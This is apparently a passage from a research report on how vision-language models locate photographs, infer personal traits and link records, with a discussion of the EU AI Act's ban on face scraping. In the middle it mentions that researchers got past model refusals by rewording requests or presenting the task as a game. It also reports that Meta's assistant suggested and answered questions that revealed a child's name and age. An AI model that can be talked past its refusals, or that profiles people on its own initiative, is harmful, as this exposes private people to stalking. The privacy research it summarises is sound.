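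Grainge and colleagues suggest that models are better at locating people-centred scenes than places in general. The amount of readable text in the images seems a simpler explanation. Many street views show a stretch of road that looks much like thousands of others.

Famous landmarks also raise scores. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, sorted 1,779 photographs from four test sets by whether a world-famous landmark dominated the picture. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 73.0% of the landmark pictures and 48.3% of the others. It came within 1 km for 30.8% and 16.1%, respectively. The share of landmark pictures ranged from 21% to 55% across the sets, so the same model can score quite differently on two benchmarks. The results for pictures without landmarks are more relevant to privacy, since people who photograph a famous landmark rarely mind others knowing which city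 they were in.

Open-weight models did worse in the PRIV-LOC tests. The best of them, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, located 36% of the GPTGeoChat pictures within 1 km, and the 7-billion version located 9%. Some low scores reflect missing answers more than poor ability. Across the four sets, o3 gave no usable coordinates for 33.1% of the photographs, often because it refused, yet it named the right city more often than any other model, 41.3% of the time on average.

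### Photographs of people and their homes

Luo and colleagues built a benchmark, DoxBench, that is closer to what a stalker might use. It has 500 iPhone photographs from six areas of California. The researchers took them themselves and posed for more than 100 of them. They sorted most of the pictures into three levels:

- Level 1 shows an identifiable person in a public place.
- Level 2 shows a home or the area right next to it, with no identifiable person.
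- Level 3 shows an identifiable person at or right next to a home.

The researchers deliberately took no pictures inside private homes, so the results are little evidence of how well models can locate a selfie taken in a bedroom. For comparison, they recruited 268 people online who had less than six months' experience of working out locations from pictures, and let them search the web. The table shows the results when each model gave a single answer, as each person did.

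| | Usable answers | Median error | Mean error | Within 564 m, of all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 140.1 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 14.8 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 11.3 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 13.6 km | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 166.6 km | 7.5% |

The last column gives the fairest comparison. The two error columns leave out unanswered photographs, and the researchers also removed outliers from the models' errors, which makes the means look better than they should. In the last column, the best models found a precise location about three times as often as untrained people did. This doesn't show that the models beat experts, and people doing an online task may try less hard than someone trying to find a particular person.

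Even the best models rarely found the exact spot. o3's first guess was on the right census block, roughly a street-level match, for 34 of the 500 photographs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was for 32. Allowing three guesses raised Gemini's total to 42, or 8.4%.

Luo and colleagues also combined the median error $d_{50}$ and the mean error $\bar{d}$ into an area, $\pi d_{50}\bar{d}$, as a rough measure of how much ground a searcher would still have to cover. For the photographs that each group answered, this area is about 16,400 square kilometres for untrained people and 154 for GPT-5. Removing outliers probably exaggerates this gap. An area of 154 square kilometres is still much too large to search on foot, but someone who also knows the person's job, school or favourite café could narrow it down a lot.

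Pictures taken in public places were the easiest to locate. The average share of first guesses within 564 m fell by 11 percentage points from level 1 to level 2, and by almost three more at level 3. A separate set of 46 photographs had most of its clues in reflections, such as those on car bodies and windows. Luo and colleagues included it because a stalker had found a Japanese singer's home from reflections in her eyes. On these pictures, o3's median error was 4.7 km, about as good as on the rest.

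*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on the level 2 and level 3 photographs. The figures below are for unaltered photographs, and the last three columns count unanswered ones as misses.

| Photographs | Model | Usable answers | Median error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | GPT-5 | 99% | 8.1 km | 21% | 78% | 96% |
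| Level 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 8.3 km | 16% | 77% | 95% |
| Level 3 | GPT-5 | 91% | 5.8 km | 19% | 59% | 89% |
| Level 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 5.1 km | 19% | 57% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues don't state how many photographs each level contained. The level 2 percentages are consistent with a total of 101 photographs, and level 3 must have had more, because they describe drawing a subset of 150 from it. They worded their requests to get around the two models' refusals, so the shares of usable answers are higher than an ordinary user would get.

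They said they left out the level 1 pictures because models could hardly locate them. Luo and colleagues had found the opposite, so the omission probably makes the models look less capable than they are.

California is also a favourable place for these models. On street views from 88 countries, GPT-5 placed only 5% of the pictures within 1 km of their true location and 20% within 25 km, with a median error of 178 km. Claude Opus 4.5 placed 8% and 21% within those distances, with a median error of 205 km. A person photographed outside her house in a less familiar country may well be harder to find, although street views are harder to locate than personal photographs.

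### What tools, hints and extra photographs add

Many chatbots can now zoom in on part of a picture and search the web before they answer. Luo and colleagues gave o3 these tools for about 30 photographs that it had located badly or not at all. Its median error fell from 64 km to 27 km, and the number of photographs it put in the right neighbourhood rose from one to nine. They had picked the photographs on which o3 had done worst, so a second attempt without tools might have produced some of this improvement.

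Another of their tests, which avoids that problem, used 50 street views from several US states, all showing people near homes. o3 came within 564 m of the true location for eight photographs (16%) without tools and 17 (34%) with them, and the median error fell from 6.4 km to 1.1 km. The sample is small, but the gain is large enough to suggest that results without tools understate what a determined user could achieve. The tests measured web search in general, so they don't show how much reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online, would contribute by itself.

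Tools don't fully make up for a weaker model. Wu and colleagues found that GeoVista, a small open model given extra training in zooming and searching, named the right city for 35.2% of photographs without dominant landmarks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 51.3% without tools, although the much larger Qwen3.5-Plus reached only 31.1%.

A person looking for someone they know often has a rough idea of where to start. *GeoContext (2026)* measures how models respond when the user supplies a location as a hint. Claude Opus 5 named a specific place within 1 km of the true location in 52.6% of trials, and Gemini Flash did so in 51.2%. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the hint itself could be close to the true location.

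Models also sometimes just repeated the hint. The two most accurate models did so in 12% and 19% of their answers, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 42%. A jealous partner who suggests the wrong address could therefore get it back and take it as confirmation.

Several photographs of a place can reveal more than one. When Wang and colleagues combined GPT-5's analyses of three photographs, they found the location within 25 km in 78% of cases, compared with 57% for single photographs in a related test. They describe using 50 sets of three, but no whole number of sets out of 50 gives the exact figure of 77.78%, so the sample may have been much smaller.

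### Do purpose-built systems do better?

Engineers built image geolocation systems long before general VLMs could locate photographs. Some divide the world into cells and choose the most likely one. Others search a database of photographs with known locations and return the location of the best match. The best of these systems beat general models on standard benchmarks, but a paper from November 2026 shows that this lead came largely from a flaw in the tests.

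In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined who took the photographs in five benchmarks. In four of them, most test pictures came from photographers who also had pictures in the data that purpose-built systems train on or search. The overlap was 98.2% for OpenStreetView-5M, the large collection behind the PRIV-LOC street-view test, and 75.3% for YFCC4k, a set of 4,536 Flickr pictures. One photographer's pictures tend to share a camera, a style and a region, so a system can get the location right by matching a test picture to another by the same person, without recognising the place.

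To measure the effect, the researchers rebuilt the reference data so that it shared no photographers with the test photos. Purpose-built systems then had to locate each photo using pictures taken by other people. General VLMs don't use the reference data, so their scores stayed the same.

| System | OpenStreetView-5M, right country: usual data | Photographers separated | YFCC4k, within 1 km: usual data | Photographers separated |
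|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK (purpose-built) | 73.6% | 46.9% | not tested | not tested |
| GeoRanker (purpose-built) | 70.8% | 47.8% | 32.7% | 12.1% |
| Simple nearest match | 70.7% | 42.4% | 27.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general) | 66.4% | 66.4% | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (general) | 57.9% | 57.9% | 17.2% | 17.2% |

The two general models moved up to first and second place on both OpenStreetView-5M, where they had been fourth and sixth, and YFCC4k, where they had been third and fifth. They took the top two places on YFCC4k at 25 km and 200 km, but GeoRanker still beat GPT-6.1 Sol at 750 km and beyond. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 41.0% of the pictures within 25 km of their true location and 54.9% within 200 km, compared with 24.4% and 38.2% for GeoRanker after the separation.

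A smaller dataset could also have hurt the purpose-built systems, so Jiang and colleagues checked this by removing the same number of pictures at random. On OpenStreetView-5M, that changed the share of pictures placed in the correct country by at most 1.24 percentage points in their main test.

On YFCC4k, the same check lowered GeoRanker's score from 32.7% to 25.1%, mainly because the researchers also removed 467 test pictures that were already in its database. Removing the photographers' other pictures lowered the score further, to 12.1%. GeoRanker also trailed Gemini by 9.5 points on test pictures whose photographers had no pictures in the database, so the reversal appears even with the original data.

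General models could also have had an unfair advantage if they had memorised the Flickr pictures in training, so the researchers looked for suspiciously exact guesses. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol each came within 10 m for only about 0.5% of the YFCC4k pictures, compared with 14.4% for a purpose-built system whose database contained some of the test pictures. This makes it unlikely that the general models often copied memorised coordinates, but they could still have learned from captions roughly where some pictures were taken.

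Another problem with the street views is that at least 274 of the 5,000 pictures in one comparison had GPS coordinates printed on them, which a VLM can read. Gemini 3.8 Flash located about 348 of the 5,000 pictures (7.0%) to within 1 km. If it read all the printed coordinates correctly, it located only about 1.6% of the other pictures that closely.

For someone whose pictures are in no reference database, then, a general model may pose a greater risk than a specialised one. Commercial tools don't clearly change this. Wu and colleagues tested one, GeoSeer, which named the right city for 30.7% of photographs, while the VLM-based methods averaged 41.2%. Specialised systems may still be more dangerous for people who have already posted many pictures with their locations, because a new photograph could be matched to one of those.

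### Can people protect their own photographs?

Removing GPS data from a file doesn't help against a VLM. Blurring a street sign may help a little, but Luo and colleagues found that it leaves other clues for the model to use. Researchers have developed two stronger methods that people can apply before posting a picture.

Adversarial perturbation makes small changes to a picture that people hardly notice but that mislead a model. Wang and colleagues computed theirs with GeoCLIP, a model similar to CLIP that matches pictures with GPS coordinates instead of captions. They chose a false location $G'$ and adjusted the picture $x'$ to bring its vector $V(x')$ closer to the vector $L(G')$ for that location:

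$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{V(x')\cdot L(G')}{\lVert V(x')\rVert\,\lVert L(G')\rVert}$$

Extra terms in the calculation penalised rough textures and changes to edges, so the picture would still look natural. Users cannot inspect the inner workings of a commercial chatbot, so the method relies on other models making mistakes similar to GeoCLIP's.

The perturbation made it much harder to find someone's street, but a model could often still tell which part of the country they were in. On the level 3 DoxBench photographs, the share that GPT-5 located within 1 km fell from 19% to 2%, within 25 km from 59% to 33%, and within 200 km from 89% to 74%. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same fall within 1 km, but its share within 200 km barely changed, from 80% to 77%.

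Processing a protected picture can also weaken the protection. In a small test, Wang and colleagues resized and compressed the protected pictures, as social media sites often do. The share that Claude Opus 4.5 located within 1 km rose from 0% to 10%, although the average error also rose slightly, which they took as a sign that the protection had held. A program designed to remove perturbations raised the share to 13%, compared with 23% for the original pictures.

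GeoCloak, which Wu and colleagues built, combines perturbation with clue editing, which changes the visible contents of the picture. A VLM lists the clues in a photograph and gives each one a score $s_i$ for how precisely it reveals the location. The system starts with the clue that has the highest $s_i/|r_i|$, where $|r_i|$ is the clue's area, so it prioritizes clues that reveal a lot but take up little space.

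An image editor might then replace the words on a sign, swap a distinctive post box for another design, or erase an object. The system checks that the main subject still looks the same and that the VLM can no longer work out the location. If either check fails, it tries again, for up to 20 rounds. It can also add a perturbation for clues too large to edit.

GeoCloak, a perturbation method, reduced the average share of photographs placed in the right city from 41.2% to 9.9% across 11 combinations of models and methods. Two earlier perturbation methods reduced it to 19.7% and 24.5%. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, GeoCloak reduced the share from 51.3% to 13.8%. People rated the quality of the pictures it altered 4.43 out of 5. The test excluded pictures dominated by famous landmarks, which would be harder to disguise without changing the subject.

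GeoCloak took a median of 8.3 minutes and $0.32 to protect each picture, which means few people would use it on a whole album. It also requires the picture's true location, and its main version sends the picture to a commercial AI provider. People can avoid sending it by running GeoCloak with open models on their own computers.

The edited picture is also partly false, which may not matter for a selfie but would matter for a news photograph or evidence of an accident. Neither method protects pictures that are already online or that other people post, and one unprotected picture of the same house could reveal its location.

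## What can a general model infer about a person's traits and life?

A photograph may suggest a person's age, job or religion even when it reveals neither a name nor a street. A VLM can infer these from the person's appearance or surroundings, and it can combine several pictures and posts into a profile. It is most reliable on traits anyone could see, such as sex and approximate age. It is much less reliable on religion and health, and it can hardly guess income at all.

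### Race, gender, age and emotion

In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed face pictures to several general models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and asked about each person's race, gender, age group and emotion. They also fine-tuned one of the models, Google's open-weight PaliGemma, by training it further on labelled examples from the public datasets FairFace and AffectNet. FairFace has about 87,000 training faces labelled for race, gender and age, and AffectNet has about 288,000 labelled for facial expression.

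The table gives the results for the fine-tuned model. The last column shows the score a program would get by always giving the most common answer in the test set, regardless of the picture.

| Trait | Number of categories | Fine-tuned PaliGemma | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 7 | 81.1% | 19.0% |
| Gender | 2 | 95.8% | 52.9% |
| Age group | 5 | 80.0% | 51.4% |
| Emotion | 8 | 59.4% | 12.5% |

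The age result is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of the test faces were in the 20 to 39 group.

A chatbot without this extra training would have done worse in 2024. AlDahoul and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model beat the original PaliGemma and the other VLMs they tried. But the datasets are public and the weights are free to download, so someone with modest skills could repeat the training. Unlike older face classifiers, GPT-4o also let a user pick out one person in a group picture by describing their haircut, clothing or posture, and ask about that person's race or age in plain language.

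"Accuracy" in these tests means agreement with the dataset's labels. Annotators sorted FairFace's Flickr pictures into seven races and two genders by how each face looked to them, which may not be how the person would describe themselves. For AffectNet, annotators chose one of eight expressions, such as happy or contemptuous. A model that labels a smiling face "happy" may match the annotator's label even if the person was just smiling for the camera. An employer who used such a model to monitor staff morale would be measuring facial expressions, which may not show how staff feel.

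### Sexual orientation, politics and religion

Race and age have at least some visible signs, but political views, religion and sexual orientation have no reliable ones in the face. Researchers have kept looking for them anyway. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, trace the idea that faces reveal such traits back to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from facial features. They cite modern studies that reported correlations between faces and political orientation, and machine learning work that extended such claims to sexual orientation.

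Critics of those studies have argued that the programs were picking up on how people present themselves. Beards, make-up and selfie angles can vary between social groups for reasons unrelated to face shape. The setting can vary too. Datta and colleagues mention research suggesting that gay people may choose more vibrant backgrounds for their profile pictures. If the critics are right, a program that does well on profile pictures from one country could fail on passport photographs of the same people, or on profile pictures from somewhere with different fashions.

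Datta and colleagues tested how two current products, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini, handle such requests. They used AI-generated faces to avoid labelling real people. They showed the models 150 of these faces and asked whether each person was gay or straight, and both models consistently refused to answer. They also showed the models pairs of faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay. Google's model refused 92% of the time and OpenAI's 91%. Because the faces weren't of real people, neither question had a correct answer, so the experiment couldn't measure how accurate the models' answers would be.

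The same models refused to draw the trait much less often than they refused to name it. The researchers took 1,002 generated faces and asked for eight altered versions of each, making the person look Hispanic, Black, white or Asian and either gay or straight. They told the models not to add other people, flags or symbols. Each model received about 8,000 requests. Google's refused five, while OpenAI's refused 24% even after five attempts, and did so more often when the request contained the word "gay".

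To test whether the "gay" and "straight" versions differed consistently, the researchers trained image classifiers to tell them apart. The classifiers were right 83% to 84% of the time for Google's pictures and 87% to 88% for OpenAI's, compared with about 50% expected by chance. When both sets of pictures came from the same request, accuracy fell to between 50% and 53%, as expected. Extra checks on zoom, background and facial expression didn't change the overall finding.

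The 88% accuracy measures how consistently a model draws its own stereotype, so it isn't proof that orientation shows in the face. It would be just as high if the stereotype were entirely false. The stereotypes also appeared in text. When the researchers asked the models to describe the altered people as characters in a novel, the descriptions differed systematically with the assigned identity, although all eight versions came from the same original face. A model that refuses to label someone may therefore still describe them in a way that depends on the label.

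Even if a face did carry some real information about a rare trait, most of the people a program picked out would not have it. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 have the trait, and that the program is right about 80% of those who have it and 80% of those who don't. It picks out 40 of the 50, but also 190 of the other 950. If $p$ is the share of people with the trait and $a$ is the program's accuracy, the share of selected people who actually have it is

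$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)(1-a)}=\frac{0.05\times 0.8}{0.05\times 0.8+0.95\times 0.2}\approx 0.17$$

About five in six of the people it selected would be wrongly labelled.

Such predictions can do harm even though they are unscientific. Datta and colleagues point out that same-sex activity is a crime in 66 countries and can carry the death penalty in six UN member states. A police officer or a relative may act on a label without checking it, so someone whom a program wrongly labels as gay may face the same violence as someone it labels correctly.

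### Clues in a room

Objects can be better evidence of a person's traits than faces. A diploma on the wall shows where someone studied, a wheelchair ramp suggests that someone in the home has a disability, and a child's drawing on the fridge suggests that the family has children. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of whether VLMs could use such clues. Earlier datasets of personal traits consisted almost entirely of pictures of people, so the researchers built one in which the clues came mainly from objects and surroundings.

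The researchers took pictures from Reddit, where most people post under pseudonyms, and chose forums likely to contain suitable ones. An annotator studied each picture, searching the web where that helped, and recorded what it revealed about the person who posted it. The researchers then read that person's comments and discarded any label the comments contradicted. This left 554 labels, including 128 for sex, 82 each for age and income, 36 for education, 31 for occupation and 26 for marital status. Most of the rest concerned places.

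In a picture of a student's room, OpenAI's GPT-4V recognised the logo of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, on the wall and guessed that the student lived in Wisconsin. In a picture of a kitchen, the model detected a document that was too small to read and gave the coordinates of the area to enlarge. The enlarged image showed a Colorado tax form. The researchers automated this process by letting the model choose three areas to enlarge, which raised its accuracy on precise locations from 59.2% to 65.8%.

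The best of the seven models tested inferred 77.6% of the labels correctly. Some models refused up to 54.5% of plainly worded requests, but presenting the task as a game got around most of these refusals.

The 77.6% roughly measures how often a model reached the same conclusion as a careful human investigator, not how many ordinary pictures expose the person who posted them. Human labelers added a label only when they found something to infer, so pictures with no useful clues didn't count against the models. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because a comment history that doesn't contradict a guess doesn't necessarily confirm it.

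The quality of the evidence also varied a lot. A tax form is good evidence of where someone lives, but guessing a person's sex from their furniture or their sexual orientation from their hair relies on stereotypes.

Cost may matter more than accuracy. Tömekçe and colleagues estimated that the models worked 480 times as fast as a human annotator and cost about 117 times less. Few people would pay an investigator to study photos of a stranger's kitchen, and that used to protect most of what people posted. The tested models are now old, and the researchers found that more capable models inferred more, so current ones would probably score higher.

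### Posts and pictures together

*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) describes a system that looks for patterns across a person's whole collection of pictures, such as those they have posted on social media. A VLM analyzes the pictures, and a language model reasons about what they have in common. The attributes it tries to infer include health conditions and psychological traits, which a single photograph would rarely reveal.

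Pictures often come with text. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how much the pictures add to what a model can infer from the text. To avoid inferring private facts about real people without their consent, they had AI models invent more than 500 social media users. A language model wrote each user a profile with 12 attributes, including age, occupation, religion and health. Other steps turned the profile into life events, posts and picture descriptions, and an image generator produced the pictures.

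Six models tried to recover the attributes, first from the text alone and then from the text and pictures together. Two AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 100. The table shows the six models' average score for eight of the attributes, with Gemini's score for comparison.

| Attribute | Text only, average | Text and pictures, average | Text and pictures, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 18.5 | 92.9 | 99.8 |
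| Age | 7.2 | 44.0 | 66.0 |
| Occupation | 59.2 | 72.2 | 78.4 |
| Hobbies | 70.2 | 61.6 | 59.5 |
| Religion | 49.1 | 53.4 | 59.1 |
| Location | 49.8 | 48.0 | 56.4 |
| Health | 35.0 | 42.9 | 50.7 |
| Income | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Adding pictures greatly improved the models' answers about sex and age, which people can usually see for themselves. It added only about four points for religion and eight for health, the two most sensitive attributes in the table, because the models already got most of that information from the posts. Pictures made the answers about hobbies worse.

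Some of these scores reflect the design of the test more than the models' abilities. With text alone, the models scored 18.5 for sex, when tossing a coin would score about 50, so they must often have given no answer. A bigger problem is that the users were invented. Li and colleagues made income depend on occupation and hobbies depend on age, and language models filled in much of the rest. Those models and the ones doing the guessing probably share similar stereotypes of how a nurse or a Buddhist posts online. Real people are less typical, so a model that relies on stereotypes would do worse with them. The researchers had first tried real posts and pictures from Reddit, and found that the models' answers were speculative and inconsistent. A model might offer five attributes for one picture and 13 for another.

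The paper also compares four of the models with 20 computer science students, who could use search engines and chatbots. The students' average score was 37.1. The paper reports an average of 54.3 for Gemini, but the 12 scores it lists for Gemini average only 49.2. The listed scores for the other three models average between 39.1 and 41.6, at most a few points above the students. Gemini did far better than the students on occupation (92 against 55) and age (61 against 22), but worse on education and relationship status. The models were also much faster. The students took about eight hours, and the fastest model took less than one hour.

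### Joining scattered records

In all of these tests, the model receives pictures and posts already grouped by person. In real life, someone's records are often scattered. A running club's photograph may show a face with no name, a delivery label may have a name and address but no face, and a medical appointment card may reveal a health condition but identify the patient only by name. Identity linkage means establishing that such records concern the same person. Each record may be harmless alone, but a stranger could use them together to learn who has the health condition and where to find them.

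The most extensive test of this ability is MultiPriv, which Sun and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. They invented 40 people and made ten images and a written description of each, with details such as faces, fingerprints, names, addresses and travel records. Four of the benchmark's nine tasks test whether a model can find private information in an image. The other five test whether it can connect pieces of information:

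- Cross-validation asks whether different images show or concern the same person.
- Single-step reasoning asks the model to work out one detail about a person from another.
- Chained reasoning requires several steps, such as going from a face to a location and then to an identity.
- Re-identification asks the model to assign known private details to the right person across several samples.
- Cross-modal association asks it to connect written details with pictures.

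The researchers tested more than 50 models, although not all of them could do the linkage tasks, which require several images at once. In the main score, a refusal counts as a failure. The researchers also scored each model on only the questions it answered, which gives a better idea of its underlying ability.

| Model | Linkage score, refusals counted as failures | Score on answered questions | Questions refused |
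|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (open-weight) | 87% | 88% | 1% |
| Llama 4 (open-weight) | 84% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| QvQ-72B (open-weight) | 63% | 70% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 91% | 45% |

GPT-5 has the lowest score in the second column and nearly the highest in the third. It could link the records about as well as any model in the table but often declined to. Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 almost never declined. Model size made little difference. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 87.1% and the 32-billion version 87.4%. A model small enough to run on an ordinary computer can therefore link the records, with no company able to refuse the request or keep a record of it.

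Simple changes to the prompt's wording helped a little. When the researchers told the models to identify the relevant details, link the evidence and then answer, Llama 4's score rose from 85% to 91% and Qwen3-VL's from 86% to 93%.

These high scores came from tidy puzzles. Sun and colleagues built each invented person around stable links, such as the same face or name, and supplied all the records the model needed. Real records contain misspelt names, old addresses and other people with the same name. The test was also small. The English scores for connecting text with pictures are all consistent with a set of 27 questions. With that few questions, one answer changes a score by almost four points, so small gaps between models mean little.

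The models were much worse at the apparently easier job of copying private information out of an image. None of them got more than 56.1% of these details exactly right in either language. That is a strict standard, since one wrong digit counts as a failure, but a wrong digit in a house number or a date of birth could also lead to a different person. Errors build up along a chain, too. If a profile depends on three links and each has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all three are correct is

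$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

so more than a quarter of such profiles would contain at least one wrong link.

### What web search adds

MultiPriv left out searches of outside databases, so its models had to work with the records they were given. A chatbot with web access can search for more records. This removes much of the need for a face database like Clearview's, because other companies have already indexed the web and the chatbot can query their indexes.

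An ordinary search engine needs words, and a VLM is good at turning a picture into words. Suppose the woman at the tram stop is wearing a lanyard with her employer's name on it. Searching for that name and the city may lead to a page of staff portraits. The model then has to compare her photograph with a few dozen others, which is far easier than searching millions of faces. It can do this without having learned her name in training. If there is no lanyard or other useful text, the search may fail unless the model can use a reverse image search or a face search engine that someone else runs.

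An incident in September 2026 shows how little information a general assistant may need when it can search a good index. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* that Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, had posted a video of herself and one of her daughters singing in the car. The girl's face was visible, but Robins had not said her name, and she told the reporter that none of her posts on the account made her children's names public. Under the video, Meta's built-in AI suggested the question "Who's the child passenger?"

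Robins clicked on it. The answer named the girl and her sister, who wasn't in the video. More suggestions followed, including one about the daughters' ages. The AI answered that one with a timeline based on birthday posts and birth announcements. One source was a picture of a newborn that the child's grandmother had shared. Most of the information seems to have come from relatives' posts over several years, so Robins could not have prevented this by being careful about her own posts.

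According to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026), Robins also described the assistant "pinpointing" her location. Meta responded that it had "missed the mark" and had fixed the issue behind the suggested questions. It is unclear from this response whether the assistant would still answer the same question if someone typed it in. *Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, adds that deleted photos were among the material, but an AI system wrote the summary, so this detail needs better evidence.

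The incident probably didn't involve face recognition, since an assistant that had recognised the girl's face would have had no reason to name her sister as well. Meta AI more likely started from Robins's account, found posts by her family and listed the children mentioned there. Meta AI is a general assistant, and nobody had to build a surveillance database for it to search, because Meta already held the posts that people had written to talk to each other on its platforms.

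Starting from face recognition, Clearview is working towards the same result with an experimental tool for researching a person. The tool is called InquiryIQ, according to Lacsina, whose article relays reporting by the magazine WIRED. Kimery (2026) also reported on it in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*. Once a face search has produced a possible identification, an AI assistant takes the name, location and other details, searches online for more, and organises the findings for the investigator.

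InquiryIQ is a purpose-built product, not a general model, and it depends on Clearview's scraped face database for its first step, getting a name from a face. A general assistant usually can't do that for a stranger. The web research that follows is much closer to what general assistants already do. Someone who got the name another way, such as from a name badge or a neighbour, could ask a general assistant to do similar research.

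Clearview says that the tool is still in testing, that police do not have it, and that a person would have to verify its findings. It calls the tool an "analyst assistant" and argues that automating the research could leave a clearer record of how investigators found things. But if the face search picks the wrong person, the assistant will research that person, and the address, employer and relatives it finds may all be real. An investigator could confirm each of these details and never recheck the face match.

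## Do rules on collecting images still reach these models?

Clearview and the developers of general VLMs both copy pictures of people from the web without asking them. European regulators have fined Clearview for this, and since February 2025 the AI Act has banned anyone from building a face database this way. The ban probably doesn't cover a VLM trained on captioned web pictures. Data protection law covers the training, but regulators disagree about whether it applies to the finished weights.

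### The four conditions of the EU ban

The ban is in Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, and the ban applies only if all of them hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. The purpose is to create or expand a facial recognition database.
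3. AI tools fill the database by untargeted scraping.
4. The images come from the internet or from CCTV footage.

The ban applies to providers, who put AI systems on the market, and deployers, who use them under their own authority. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The second condition is the main difficulty for general models. The Commission defines a database as any collection of data "specially organized for rapid search and retrieval by a computer". A facial recognition database lets a user compare a new face with the faces in it and find likely matches. It may be temporary or spread over several places, and it may have other purposes as long as someone can use it for face recognition.

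Scraping stays untargeted even if the crawler follows robots.txt, the file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. A company also can't avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until it has collected everyone. Searching for one criminal, or for a defined group of trafficking victims, is targeted, so the ban doesn't apply.

These are the European Commission's interpretations, and courts may disagree. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

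The table applies the four conditions to three products.

| Condition | Face search engine | VLM trained on captioned web images | VLM with live image search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system marketed, put into service or used | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose is to create or expand a facial recognition database | Yes, an index of face vectors | Probably not, unless the weights or the stored training pictures count | Doubtful, since it may show matches without storing them |
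| Untargeted scraping with AI tools | Yes | Untargeted, but the crawler may not use AI | Probably not, because it looks for one person |
| Images from the internet or CCTV | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likely result | Banned | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |

It makes more sense to apply the requirement for AI tools to the whole process, from the crawl to the finished collection, than to the crawler alone. A simple crawler needs no AI, and Clearview's crawlers copy every image they find, with its face detector running only afterwards. If the Commission looked only at the crawler, Clearview might escape a ban that seems to have been written with it in mind. Bundesnetzagentur's example of a banned system is an AI scraper that fills a face database with several billion images from social media. If the whole process counts, a VLM developer who uses an AI model to filter scraped pictures, as LAION-400M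 did with CLIP, could meet the third condition too. For that developer, arguing that the collection is not a facial recognition database is a better defence than arguing that the crawler uses no AI.

### Are a model's weights a database?

The best argument that these models are facial recognition databases is that they can identify people from their faces. Webster and Furon used one CLIP-type model to name about a third of the people they tested, with very few mistakes. A chat model can take a face and return a name within seconds, which looks a lot like search and retrieval. The model's maker may have built it for other purposes, but the Commission doesn't require face recognition to be a database's only purpose.

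Data protection law offers further support. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains that information from training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters in a mathematical form, and that someone may be able to extract it. The Board adds that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. The argument is that if 512 numbers can represent a face in Clearview's index, the billions of numbers in a model can represent many faces.

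The best argument on the other side relies on the words "specially organized". Training adjusts a model's weights to make its answers more accurate. Nobody arranges the weights so that a program can look a person up, and those that help to recognise an actor also help with other tasks. The EDPB itself observes that models usually contain no records that someone could isolate. The Commission describes a facial recognition database as one in which the computer compares a new face with stored images. A VLM stores no images to compare, and it can't return the picture or web page from which it learned a name. Even Webster and Furon had to supply the list of names in their experiment.

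Treating a model's weights as a database would also make the ban hard to follow. Similar models can differ greatly in how many people they can name, so a developer might discover only after training that a model recognised enough people to be illegal. Courts usually expect the law to give clearer warning before they impose a large fine.

The argument against is stronger, because the Commission's definition requires data to be organised for retrieval and weights are not. But a court might still reject it. Courts split on a similar question in copyright law in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because they did not store those pictures. A week later, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts could make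 the models reproduce them. Neither case was about faces, and copyright law has its own definitions.

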